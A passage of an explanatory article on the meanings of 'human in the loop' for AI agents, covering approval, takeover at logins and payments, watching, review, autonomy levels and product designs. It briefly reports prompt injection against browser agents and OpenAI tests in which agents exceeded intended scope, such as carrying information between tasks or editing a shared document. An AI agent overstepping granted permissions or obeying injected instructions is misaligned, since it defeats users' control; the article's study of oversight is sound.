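# What "human in the loop" means in deployed AI agents: assistance, handover of control, approval and review of finished work

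## One phrase, several jobs

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in operating an automated system. In the strict sense, the system stops at some step until the person acts. Companies that sell AI agents use the phrase to reassure people that somebody stays in charge, but it covers work as different as typing a password, agreeing to a purchase, watching a screen and reading a report the next morning. A person who does one of these jobs well may still be unable to prevent the mistakes that another job would catch.

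An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as clicking, running code or sending messages, over several steps. The model itself only produces output. Software around it, called the harness, turns some of that output into actions and feeds the results back. Each of these actions is a tool call. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe a typical call as an operation's name and its arguments. In an OpenAI code sample for developers, the operation cancels a customer's order and its only argument is the order number. The model uses the result of each call to choose the next step, and the cycle continues until the task ends or something interrupts it.

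A plain chatbot answers and then waits, but many products now both chat and act, so any count of agents needs a criterion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 products on the market at the end of 2025. It included only systems that could reliably make at least three tool calls on their own, could work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, and had write access to a computer, meaning they could change things as well as read them. The difference between chatbots and agents matters for the person in the loop because an agent's bad tool call can do harm directly. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm when somebody acts on it, so the user is a checkpoint even if nobody designed one.

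Agents also read web pages, emails and files as they work, and an attacker can hide instructions there to divert the agent from the user's task. This is called prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues note that in 2025 security researchers found several prompt injection weaknesses in Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. The user may never see the text that changed what the agent did.

The March 2025 Axios article *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* describes three ways the industry uses the phrase. In the first, AI assists people, who give it instructions and steer it. In the second, AI hands over control to a person at key moments. For example, Operator, OpenAI's agent for online errands, switched into a "takeover mode" so the user could enter login or payment details. In the third, people review the final work, as the human "checkers" at Goldman Sachs do.

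The list is sensible, but its middle item, handover, combines two jobs. Axios introduced handover with the prediction that systems would build in "checkpoints" for people, and a takeover is not really a checkpoint. In a takeover, the user personally carries out a step, such as typing a password the agent lacks. A user who answers yes or no to "Place this order?" is doing a separate job, approval, which involves only giving permission while the agent does the buying. Approval comes as a confirmation when developers have trained the model itself to ask, and as a permission prompt when the surrounding software imposes the question regardless of the model's output.

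Watching is another job again. The agent does not wait for the watcher, so silence counts as consent, and a moment's inattention lets the next action through. Among the 30 products in the Index, five offered a "watch mode" for real-time oversight of critical actions, and 20 documented some way to pause or stop a run. Four that worked autonomously had no documented stop option. (Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence with the companies and did not test the products, so these are counts of what developers disclosed.)

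Vendors use the phrase differently. In May 2026, OpenAI's developer guide called approvals "the human-in-the-loop path for tool calls". Microsoft, in a February 2026 tutorial for its own agent software, applied the phrase to any input an agent requires from a user, including approval. Of the 30 indexed products, 20 supported the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools. Its version of 28 July 2026 uses the phrase in a sense closer to OpenAI's, recommending a human in the loop who can deny tool calls. This is only a recommendation, since the protocol lets the model find and call tools automatically and prescribes no particular way of involving the user.

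### Where the phrase comes from

The loop was originally a feedback loop, in which a control system compares its actual state with the desired one and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Smith's (1967) NASA volume on the "man in the loop", in *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*, describes how engineers modelled the pilot as a component of the loop with a reaction delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Early aircraft were unstable without the pilot's control. Autopilots later took over the stabilizing, and the pilot became a "systems manager". Smith noted that a pilot who may have to step in must already be actively monitoring, and that even then a human operator can need 15 to 30 seconds to adapt to the system's behaviour, which may be too long in an emergency.

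Military writers turned the pilot's position into a scale. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. Three years later Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out definitions that others still cite:

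- With a human in the loop, a robotic weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it.
- With a human out of the loop, it needs no human input at all.

The same scale applies to AI agents, with "make a tool call" in place of "use force". A human is in the loop if the agent waits for approval, and on the loop if the agent proceeds while someone watches and can stop it.

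*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) argues that being on the loop is harder than being in it or out of it. Barshi, who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, compares it to supervising a coffee maker through the night. The supervisor has nothing to do until the machine fails, and must then know what state it was in and what should have come next. Someone who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop and sleeps well, while a driver taking a manual car through city traffic is in the loop and knows what the car is doing.

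Human Rights Watch classed weapons as fully autonomous when human supervision "on the loop" is very limited. Supervision can become that limited through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. An operator who reliably agrees with the machine adds little, even if the system diagram shows a human supervisor.

The scale has a deeper weakness, which is that a person's place on it depends on where the loop is drawn. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, gives the example of a driver using cruise control. The driver is in the loop if it covers all of driving, including the decision to switch cruise control on, but the same driver doing the same things is on the loop if it covers only speed and distance. DiNapoli, a lawyer in the US Army, adds that neither label sets a minimum standard for what the person contributes. He borrows a list of nine roles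 from the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, and a person in any of them would qualify as a human in the loop. The roles include correcting errors, slowing a process down, absorbing liability and being a "warm body" whose job somebody wanted to preserve. He proposes dropping the vocabulary altogether, at least for the US Department of Defense. That seems too drastic for agents, because anyone can check whether the software waits for a person at a given step, although this doesn't show whether the person could have noticed anything wrong.

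Software developers have begun to use the terms differently. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) describes a programmer who inspects the code an agent writes as "in the loop". A programmer "on the loop" improves the specifications, quality checks and instructions that govern the agent, so that its next batch of code is better. This is system design, so a reader who takes "on the loop" to mean watching the agent and being able to stop it will misunderstand the claim.

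In machine learning, "humans in the loop" also refers to the people who select and label a model's training data, and who score its answers so that further training can favour the better ones. They shape the model in general, but they see no particular user's task and cannot stop a payment or correct a report, so they do none of the jobs at issue when an agent is running. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that one person now fills the roles from all three traditions. The user of an agent has to prevent accidents, as a pilot does, and authorize serious actions, as a weapons operator does, while their clicks may become training data for a later model. The same user is also trying to finish the task for which they started the agent.

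### Telling the jobs apart

Four questions separate the jobs better than any preposition does.

The information a person sees depends on their role and the product. An approver may get one line about one proposed action, and a reviewer may get a polished document with no record of how it was produced. Of the 30 products in the Index, ten gave users a detailed record of actions with the model's visible reasoning, and six showed summarized reasoning without detailed tool records.

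Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a database, are irreversible, meaning that nobody can easily undo their effects. For these actions, what a person can achieve depends mostly on whether they act before or after the effect. A reviewer who finds an error in an email the day after it was sent can no longer stop it.

The person in the loop may have the power to supply something missing, block an action, edit the work or undo it. Zhu and Cai warn that having a takeover button does not by itself prove that the person has effective control, and the same caution applies to a stop button that nobody has reason to press.

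"Human" can also refer to different people. Zhu and Cai distinguish three roles: the party that delegates the task, the operator who approves or monitors on that party's behalf, and the people affected by the results. At home, the first two are usually the same person. In a company, the manager who bought the agent, the employee who clicks "approve" and the customer whose order is lost may be three different people.

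| Job | What the person sees | Before or after the effect | Power | Who it usually is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | The task, the plan, interim results | Before the work and between steps | Supply goals and corrections; edit the plan | The user |
| Takeover | The login page, payment page or form itself | Before; the person performs the step | Supply what the agent lacks, or decline | The user who holds the account |
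| Approval | A description of one proposed action | Before | Block | The user, or an employee |
| Watching | The run as it unfolds | After some actions, before others | Block what has not yet happened | The user, or an employee on duty |
| Final-work review | The finished output | After the agent's actions, ideally before anyone relies on the result | Edit or reject; sometimes undo | The user, an employee, or an outside professional such as an accountant |

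### User roles and autonomy levels

Researchers more often rank agents than jobs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to a ten-level one that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work, and cites the levels of driving automation as a later, related scale. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

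Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. Autonomy is therefore the developer's choice and is separate from the agent's ability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy. They illustrate this with a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. They keep the model, the tools and the request fixed and vary only the user's role.

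At level 1, the user is an operator, who plans the research and asks the agent for search terms, summaries or code snippets. At level 2, the user is a collaborator, who edits the agent's plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take control of the agent's work at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant, who comments and asks for changes but may be unable to take over directly. At level 4, the user is an approver, whom the agent involves only when it cannot get past an obstacle or needs a credential, such as a password, or consent for a consequential action. At level 5, the user is an observer, who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

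These roles only partly match the five jobs. Operator, collaborator and consultant are degrees of assistance. Takeover is clearest at level 2, but requests for passwords also appear at levels 3 and 4. Level 4 therefore includes both supplying a password and approving an action, though the TrustX framework's short restatement of it includes the approval and omits the password. The observer watches and has only one, crude way to intervene. No level covers review of finished work. The level 5 agent delivers a finished report, but the scheme doesn't address whether anybody checks it before using it. This isn't a flaw in a scale meant to measure how independently agents run, but it makes the level a poor guide to who might catch an error.

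A single product can also have more than one level. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, from the 2025 edition, rates OpenAI's agent, released in July 2025, at levels 2 to 4. It is level 2 because the user can take over and hand control back, and the agent can pass control to the user. It is level 3 because the agent can ask for feedback, and level 4 because it sometimes goes ahead if no feedback comes. The entry also lists user input at checkout, a watch mode for sensitive tasks and a pause button. One user could therefore steer the agent, take over from it, approve a purchase and watch it work, all in one afternoon. Staufer and colleagues add that the same chat window also handles ordinary questions at level 1, so users may not anticipate which requests will set off real actions.

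Other products in the same edition worked differently. Comet was at levels 4 to 5 and, once started, ran without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent had for sensitive operations. Breeze, a tool from the software company HubSpot that businesses use to build their own agents, was at levels 1 to 3 while someone was setting up an agent and at level 5 once events such as a change in the data triggered the agent automatically. By default, Breeze required approval for actions, but automatically triggered agents could run in the background without it, so an employee who had been closely involved in building an agent might take no part in its runs.

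## Assistance: the person sets the task and steers it

In assistance, a person gives an AI system its task and may help it along, while the system does most of the work. The person may write one instruction, called a prompt, and do nothing more, or they may edit a plan, answer the system's questions or send a draft back with corrections.

A plain chatbot's design puts the user in the loop. The model produces nothing until somebody writes a prompt, and its answer has no effect until somebody sends the drafted email, runs the code or follows the advice.

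But neither act involves checking the answer. Somebody who asks for a summary of the tax rules because they don't know them is unlikely to notice a mistake in it, and they can forward it to a colleague without reading to the end. The design guarantees only that a person could stop a bad answer, and whether they do depends on what they know and how much they care.

### What changes when the system acts

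An agent makes the second act unnecessary because it sends the email itself. Unless the developer has added a confirmation or a permission prompt, the user's instruction may be the last thing anyone does before the email goes out. One instruction can also cover more work. Someone correcting ten files with a chatbot has to ask, copy, look and ask again, and so sees each piece in passing, while someone using an agent can ask once and see only the result.

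In a passage quoted by Axios, Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, wrote that humans are "very much steering the ship" even if they aren't always rowing. Data on coding agents fit that description fairly well. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100.

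The researchers also had a model read the sessions and attribute every meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. They steered mainly through planning, so a user who planned well may have had no part in a harmful execution decision, such as deleting the wrong folder.

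Good steering seems to matter. For work of the same type and value, 15% of sessions succeeded when the user appeared to be a novice at the task, compared with 28% to 33% when the user appeared to be intermediate or above. Success here required hard evidence, such as passing tests. However, a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that goes smoothly may make its user look more expert.

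How much people steer depends on the product as well as the task. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median conversation in ordinary chat or in Cowork, another Anthropic product, took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. For 26 of the 31 kinds of output shown, users left more of the decisions to Claude in Claude Code than in the other two products. An overall gap remained among conversations that ran on the same model, so differences in model capability don't fully explain it.

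### What "augmentation" measures

In March 2025 an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that AI use was 57% augmentation and 43% automation, and concluded that in most cases "AI isn't replacing people but collaborating with them". The figures come from *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which analysed conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, from December 2024 and January 2025 and left out business customers.

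The Index sorts conversations into five types. Two count as automation:

- In a directive conversation, the user hands over a task, such as translating a document, and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.
- In a feedback loop, the user reacts to the result and Claude tries again, as when someone asks for an edited email and then for a more casual version.

The other three count as augmentation:

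- In task iteration, the user and Claude refine the work together.
- In learning, the user asks for an explanation.
- In validation, the user gets feedback from Claude.

Some conversations fall into neither group. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) breaks the shares down by task, and for searching for information it gives 65% augmentation, 27% automation and 8% filtered out. Such a remainder probably explains why Anthropic (2026), in its January report *Economic primitives*, put the figures for January 2025 at 56% and 41%, slightly below the ones its spokesperson had used. The same report traced the split on Claude.ai over the following months (the August totals here follow from the changes it gives):

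| Conversations from | Augmentation | Automation | Directive alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The March report, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), shows that augmentation then rose slightly again in February 2026. It also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months iterated more and handed over whole tasks less often than newer users. This is evidence against the idea that people stop steering as they gain experience, although those who disliked working this way may have stopped using Claude. The June edition keeps the two categories but uses them mainly to compare groups of users.

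Automation was more common where businesses built Claude into their own software through its programming interface, or API. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that 77% of business uses there followed automation patterns, against about 50% on Claude.ai. The gap was wider when counted by task, with automation dominant in 97% of tasks done through the API and 47% on Claude.ai. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which gives these task figures, notes that output from the API can flow directly to end users or into other systems. When it does, no one performs even the chatbot user's second act. Automation in the API traffic had dropped sharply by February 2026, but Anthropic still described these workflows as having "less need for a human in the loop".

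Whether a conversation counts as augmentation doesn't show how closely the person supervised Claude. If a user asks for a translation and then spends an hour checking it line by line, the conversation is still directive and counts as automation. Learning conversations count as augmentation, even when the user believes a false explanation. The person in a feedback loop looks at each version and asks for changes, which is closer to supervision than much of what falls under augmentation. In validation, which counts as augmentation, Claude checks the person's work.

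The Index also does not measure the stakes. It counts conversations, so a translated paragraph counts as much as a long session that changes a company's records. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data how people use Claude's output in practice. The spokesperson's numbers were good evidence that many individual customers went back and forth with a chatbot in early 2025, but they did not measure how many of those customers caught an error.

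### When the agent needs help

The person can also help the agent. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents a Microsoft research prototype built around this idea. Its coordinating agent, the Orchestrator, assigns steps to a team made up of the user and agents that browse the web, write code or handle files.

Work begins with what the researchers call co-planning. If the request is unclear, the Orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the plan, and nothing runs until the user accepts it. This lets the agent use what the user knows before it wastes time. For example, someone who asks for a laptop charger may know that only the manufacturer's site sells the official one, while a sensible-looking plan would send the agent to Amazon.

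During co-tasking, the next stage, the user can interrupt, change the remaining steps or operate the agent's browser. The Orchestrator can also interrupt the user, but it is instructed to try the other agents first. It might ask about a substitute for a sold-out product or ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out.

A person who accepts a plan may still not know what the agent will do. Mozannar and colleagues often found that agents performed more actions within a step than its description implied. Some participants in their user study also complained that the system ignored their changes to the plan.

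To test whether help improves results, the team used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that can require web browsing, reading files and running code. A language model without tools played the user. It commented on plans, helped when the agents got stuck, and gave its own answer if they produced none. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and completed 30.3% of the tasks without help.

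In one version the simulated user was also GPT-4o, but it had a human-written plan for solving each question. Completion rose to 51.9%, a relative gain of 71%. The system asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks, an average of 1.1 times in each of those tasks. In another version the simulated user had no extra information but ran on a stronger model, o4-mini. Completion rose to 42.6%, and the system asked for help in 4.3% of tasks.

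The experiment supports the claim that an agent does better with access to someone who knows more. It is weaker evidence that occasional help requiring little effort improves results. Besides answering those few requests, the better-informed user gave feedback on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so some of the 21.6-point gain may be the user's own work. The human-written plans often contained the correct answer. The researchers tuned the simulated user not to reveal it, but they found that it still did so in 6% of the tasks where the system produced its own final answer.

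Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human help, since real users can step in whenever they like. But real users can also be away when the agent needs help, and many people delegate a task because they have no plan for solving it. The size of the gain is also specific to the agents tested, which were weak by 2026 standards and had more to learn from a helper.

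In a smaller study, 12 real users each spent an hour with the system. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing ticket prices at an aquarium. Participants often edited the plans to add their preferences, and many found this easy. They were less consistent about checking the results. One noticed that the agent had looked for aquarium prices somewhere other than the official site, then decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another received five of six recipes and thought that was probably enough. A sample of 12 is too small to establish how common such choices are, but these participants could steer an agent's work and still accept a result they had doubts about.

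### Work that starts without a new prompt

Steering takes time, and an agent that needs direction has to wait for it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were logging six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reported from the same study that the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, but the figures show why a vendor would want agents that can continue without the user.

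OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (April 2026) announced agents that run in the cloud and "keep working even when you're not". Teams share the agents, so the person who relies on an agent's work may not be the colleague who wrote its instructions.

ChatGPT Work, released in July, brought a similar arrangement to individual users. The agent works across a user's apps and files, for hours if necessary. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes its Scheduled Tasks, which can run once, repeat on a schedule, start when an event occurs or monitor something for changes. The agent might refresh a meeting agenda every week from new messages, or update a presentation whenever feedback arrives by email. It can also turn incoming messages into revised documents and share important changes with the user's team while the user is away.

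OpenAI tells users that they "remain in control" because they decide what the agent can access, when it should check in and when it needs approval. These decisions give users real control, but they can make them all in advance and then forget about them. An event trigger also gives other people some influence over the run. If emailed feedback triggers an update, the sender determines when the agent works and supplies part of what it reads.

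OpenAI went further on 29 September 2026 with "dots", always-on agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work and follows up by text message, email and Slack. It often passes work to other agents, and a time budget guides how long it works. According to an appendix in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model, dots follow a custom confirmation policy. OpenAI tightened this policy after its testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and asked users for confirmation. In the scenarios OpenAI retested, the changes helped even when a user had told the dot never to ask permission.

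Two of the tests concern how long an instruction remains valid. In one, OpenAI changed the circumstances partway through a task, for example by withdrawing a permission. Dots behaved acceptably in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the permission itself explicitly changed. In the other, OpenAI gave a dot a starting task, then five or ten related tasks, then a final one. The dot's permissions often changed between tasks without notice, so it had to work out the limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for going beyond the intended scope when there were five tasks in between, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe. They included carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document.

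### One instruction, weeks of work

Someone who tells a dot to keep a supplier list up to date and then gives it no further instructions for a month is arguably still in the loop. They chose the goal, granted the access and can withdraw it, and the permission test suggests that a dot will usually respect an explicit change. The dot will also check with them at times. When OpenAI flooded dots with simulated emails, about a third of them attacks, the dots commonly held back from risky actions and notified or asked the user. On this view, the loop runs from the first instruction to the next correction, and the two can be far apart. People often give standing instructions to banks and assistants without feeling that they have lost control of their affairs.

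One objection to this is that "human in the loop" strictly means a step waits until the person acts, and most of the dot's steps don't wait for anyone. The user wrote the instruction before the later facts existed, and cannot correct a decision they don't know about. The chained-task test illustrates this concern, since errors grew as work piled up and nobody restated the limits. Zhu and Cai distinguish the authority a person delegates from the persistence of an agent's goals, memory and credentials, and warn against treating memory and lasting authority as interchangeable. For example, a dot may remember that it once had permission to contact a supplier and still be wrong to do so after the contract has ended.

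The second answer is better for most of the month, but it shouldn't be taken as a judgment of the whole arrangement. The user is in the loop whenever the dot stops and waits for their decision, and on the loop while they are following its progress and could intervene. They are out of the loop for the changes it makes overnight, even if they wrote the instruction that started the work.

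## Handing over the controls at logins and payments

A takeover differs from an approval in that the person performs a step instead of judging it. Someone can type a password correctly without knowing what the agent will do next, and can judge a purchase sensibly without touching the keyboard.

A takeover gives the user a limited veto, since the task stops if they won't type the password. The veto comes wherever the website asks for a login, which may be nowhere near the risky step. For example, an agent might need a password to look up a balance of loyalty points, which is harmless, and then need nothing more from the user to spend the points.

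### Operator's takeover mode

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 to US subscribers on its Pro plan. The agent worked in a remote browser, which it viewed through screenshots and controlled with a simulated mouse and keyboard. As OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes it, a login went roughly like this:

1. The agent reached a page that required a login, payment details or a CAPTCHA, and asked the user to take over. OpenAI had trained the model to ask, so the request depended on the model recognizing the page for what it was.
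2. The user took control of the remote browser and typed the password.
3. While the user was in control, Operator neither collected nor took screenshots of what they entered.
4. The user handed control back, and the agent continued the task inside the user's account.

This protected the password, but once the agent resumed, its screenshots would include whatever the account page displayed, such as past orders or a home address.

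OpenAI chose to keep passwords away from Operator even though the agent could have used them. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a safety test in which testers put an email address and password in the prompt and told the agent to start an order on a DNA supplier's website. The agent reached the upload page in all ten attempts.

Users could also take control at any time, and Operator handed it back when it got stuck. As a separate safeguard, Operator asked before submitting an order or sending an email. OpenAI trained the model to refuse banking transactions, so there was no handover for those.

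### Why agents hand over control

The reason OpenAI gave most often for handing control to the user is secrecy. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the company explained that the model doesn't need passwords and that it is safer if the model never sees them. A prompt injection can't make the model leak a password it never received. But a separate form or a password manager can deliver the password just as well without showing it to the model, so the user doesn't have to operate the browser to keep it secret.

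A website uses a password, often with a code sent to a phone, to confirm that the account holder is present. A CAPTCHA tests only whether some human is present, so a user who solves one and then hands control back to the agent lets software past a check meant to keep it out. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reported in November that Delta, United Airlines and Amazon were banning purchases by agents.

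A card number is a secret, and entering it at a checkout is also how most people agree to pay online. A digital wallet can keep the number secret while still leaving the person to authorize the payment.

When an agent gets stuck, a person has to use their own skill to help it. A form can't replace that skill because nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Full takeover has lasted longest for stuck agents, while designers have found substitutes for it in many other cases.

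### From typing a password to approving its use

ChatGPT agent absorbed Operator on 17 July 2025 and kept its takeover mode. The agent could read an inbox through its connections to apps such as Gmail, but to act on such a site it needed the user to take over the browser and log in. The user then stayed logged in, because the agent's browser kept cookies, the small files websites use to recognize a returning browser, for as long as each site allowed. Operator already had a button for logging out of every site at once, so it had long-lived sessions too.

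OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work. At first, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser could not sign in or pay, according to the July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. A task stopped when it reached a login page, and the user had to do everything behind the login. For a few weeks, users had to do more themselves than they had with Operator.

That changed with a new sign-in form, which Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* dates to 25 August 2026. OpenAI's help page, as of late November, describes the process. When the agent reaches a supported login page, a second AI model checks the request and the password's destination for signs of phishing. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live site. They then type a username and password, which go directly to the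 remote browser. The agent's model doesn't see them and OpenAI doesn't store them. The agent continues in the signed-in session, which stays available for later tasks until it expires.

The user now fills in two boxes and perhaps a security code, whereas Operator's user had to control a browser. Users can still take full control when a task gets stuck, which was common early on. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a reviewer's test the day after release. The feature didn't work at all in Safari on a Mac. Some sites blocked the login, and sometimes the agent asked the reviewer to take over a screen that had frozen. On an iPhone, a simple login worked, but on another site the reviewer had to take over to get through several CAPTCHA challenges.

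With dots, users may only have to approve a login instead of typing it. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported at the September 2026 launch that dots could use saved passwords without exposing them to the model. On 2 December, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced a smoother version in which, once the user approves, the dot fills in a login saved in ChatGPT's own password manager or in the third-party manager 1Password.

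Users now take over for actions that agents used to refuse. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's help pages, reports that users must take over to change a password or transfer money. Operator's users typed a password so that the agent could act, but this takeover works as a checkpoint because the user carries out a consequential step that the agent is not allowed to take.

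Payments changed in a similar way. With Instant Checkout, OpenAI's first attempt at shopping inside ChatGPT, the user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, shipping and payment details. It worked only with certain merchants, according to Fortune (2026). ChatGPT Wallet, released on 13 November 2026, lets a dot use a merchant's existing checkout. The user saves a card once. Before each payment, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and selected card, then authorizes the purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID or Touch ID. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* adds that the user can see any available shipping or recurring-payment terms. After approval, the card network issues a substitute number, so neither the agent nor the merchant gets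 the real one.

Wallet began with US Pro subscribers and reached US Plus subscribers on 2 December. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* points out that dots can also make approved purchases with cards already saved on merchants' websites. The biometric check is part of Wallet, so a user who expects a fingerprint request before every purchase could be wrong about what protects them.

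### How other vendors divide the work

Google described a similar division for the agent in its Chrome browser in December 2025. Chrome asks the user's permission before the agent signs in with Google's password manager, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. Before a purchase or payment, the agent is supposed to pause and either ask for approval or hand over control by asking the user to complete the step.

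Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which entered a limited test in August 2025, avoided most sign-in handovers by working inside the user's own browser, where the user is often already logged in. Users controlled which sites Claude could access, and Claude asked before making purchases or taking other high-risk actions. Anthropic blocked it from some categories of website, including financial services. OpenAI's Chrome extension for Codex, its coding agent, can also use existing signed-in sessions. Users of either extension may never decide whether to log the agent in, because they had already logged in for their own use, perhaps weeks before installing the extension.

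Link, the digital wallet owned by the payments company Stripe, handles only the payment. A connected agent does the shopping and sends Link a "spend request" at checkout. The user approves the amount of every purchase with a passkey, face or fingerprint, and the card details stay private. Link works much like ChatGPT Wallet, except that the agent can come from another company. In that case, the wallet provider has to ask the user to consent to a purchase it did not help choose.

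### Signed records of consent

When an agent pays, a merchant or bank may later need to establish what the customer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025 for any company to use, records this in "mandates". A mandate is a digital document with a cryptographic signature, which lets others check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. The original version had three kinds:

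- A Cart Mandate fixes one purchase, including the merchant, the items and the price. The merchant signs it to guarantee the offer, and the user signs it to accept.
- An Intent Mandate records what the user wants before anyone has chosen a particular item. It contains a description in ordinary language and an expiry time, and can also list acceptable merchants or products and require that the purchase be refundable.
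- A Payment Mandate tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part, and whether the buyer was present.

If the buyer is present, the agent fills the cart and the buyer signs to approve those exact contents. If the buyer will be away, they sign the Intent Mandate in advance, and the agent can complete a purchase that meets the mandate's conditions without asking again. A merchant can require the buyer to come back and confirm.

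A user might sign an Intent Mandate for a quiet, refundable room in central Chicago on 12 and 13 March, for at most $500. Software can check the dates, the price and the refund rule, but the agent decides what "quiet" and "central" mean and picks the hotel. If the user named no merchants, it also picks the seller. The signature is good evidence that the user agreed to those words, but it doesn't show whether a room above a bar counts as quiet.

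When Visa and OpenAI announced a partnership on agent payments in June 2026, Visa told Fortune that it expected agents to notify people to approve most purchases at first. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026), coding agents could eventually buy computing services on their own within limits the user sets.

ChatGPT Wallet launched only for purchases made with the buyer present. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reported that each authorization creates a record of what the user permitted, and that OpenAI plans to let users set rules in advance on spending, product categories and time periods. Such rules would need careful wording. An Intent Mandate with a $100 limit would be permission to buy, but Tom's Guide recommends telling a dot that a budget is a spending limit and not permission to buy, because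 somebody who sets aside $100 for a coffee maker may not want one to arrive tomorrow.

### One hotel booking, two designs

The table compares what the same user still does when booking the same hotel room with Operator, as it worked in January 2025, and with a dot and ChatGPT Wallet, as they worked in early December 2026. The hotel's website accepts agents, and the user has already saved a login and a card for the dot.

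| Step | Operator, January 2025 | Dot with Wallet, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Decides the city, dates and budget | Decides the city, dates and budget |
| Search | Can follow the browser; decides nothing unless the agent asks | May be away; can open the dot's computer to look |
| Sign-in | Sees the live login page; types the password and solves any CAPTCHA | Sees the site's address and the saved login; decides whether the dot may use it. On later trips, sees nothing while the session lasts |
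| Card details | Sees the live checkout page; types the card number | Enters nothing |
| Commitment | Sees the agent's question about submitting the booking; answers yes or no | Sees the merchant, items, total and card; authorizes with face or fingerprint |
| Afterwards | Checks the hotel's confirmation | Checks the hotel's confirmation, since approval in Wallet doesn't guarantee a booking |

The 2026 design removes most of the typing but still leaves the decision to pay with the user. It improves that decision in one respect, because Wallet asks the user only to confirm the total, whereas Operator's user had to concentrate on entering a sixteen-digit card number and an expiry date.

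The older design had an accidental benefit, though. To type the card number, the user had to visit the hotel's checkout page, where they might notice that the rate was non-refundable or that the agent had booked for one guest instead of two. Wallet removes that step, and OpenAI doesn't list cancellation terms among the details on Wallet's approval screen. They may appear in the item description, but a user who wants to be sure has to open the dot's browser and look.

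The sign-in row changes most between the first trip and the second. The user decides on the first trip whether the dot may enter their account, but on the second the dot may already be signed in, and the payment screen could be the first thing the user sees.

### What signing in permits

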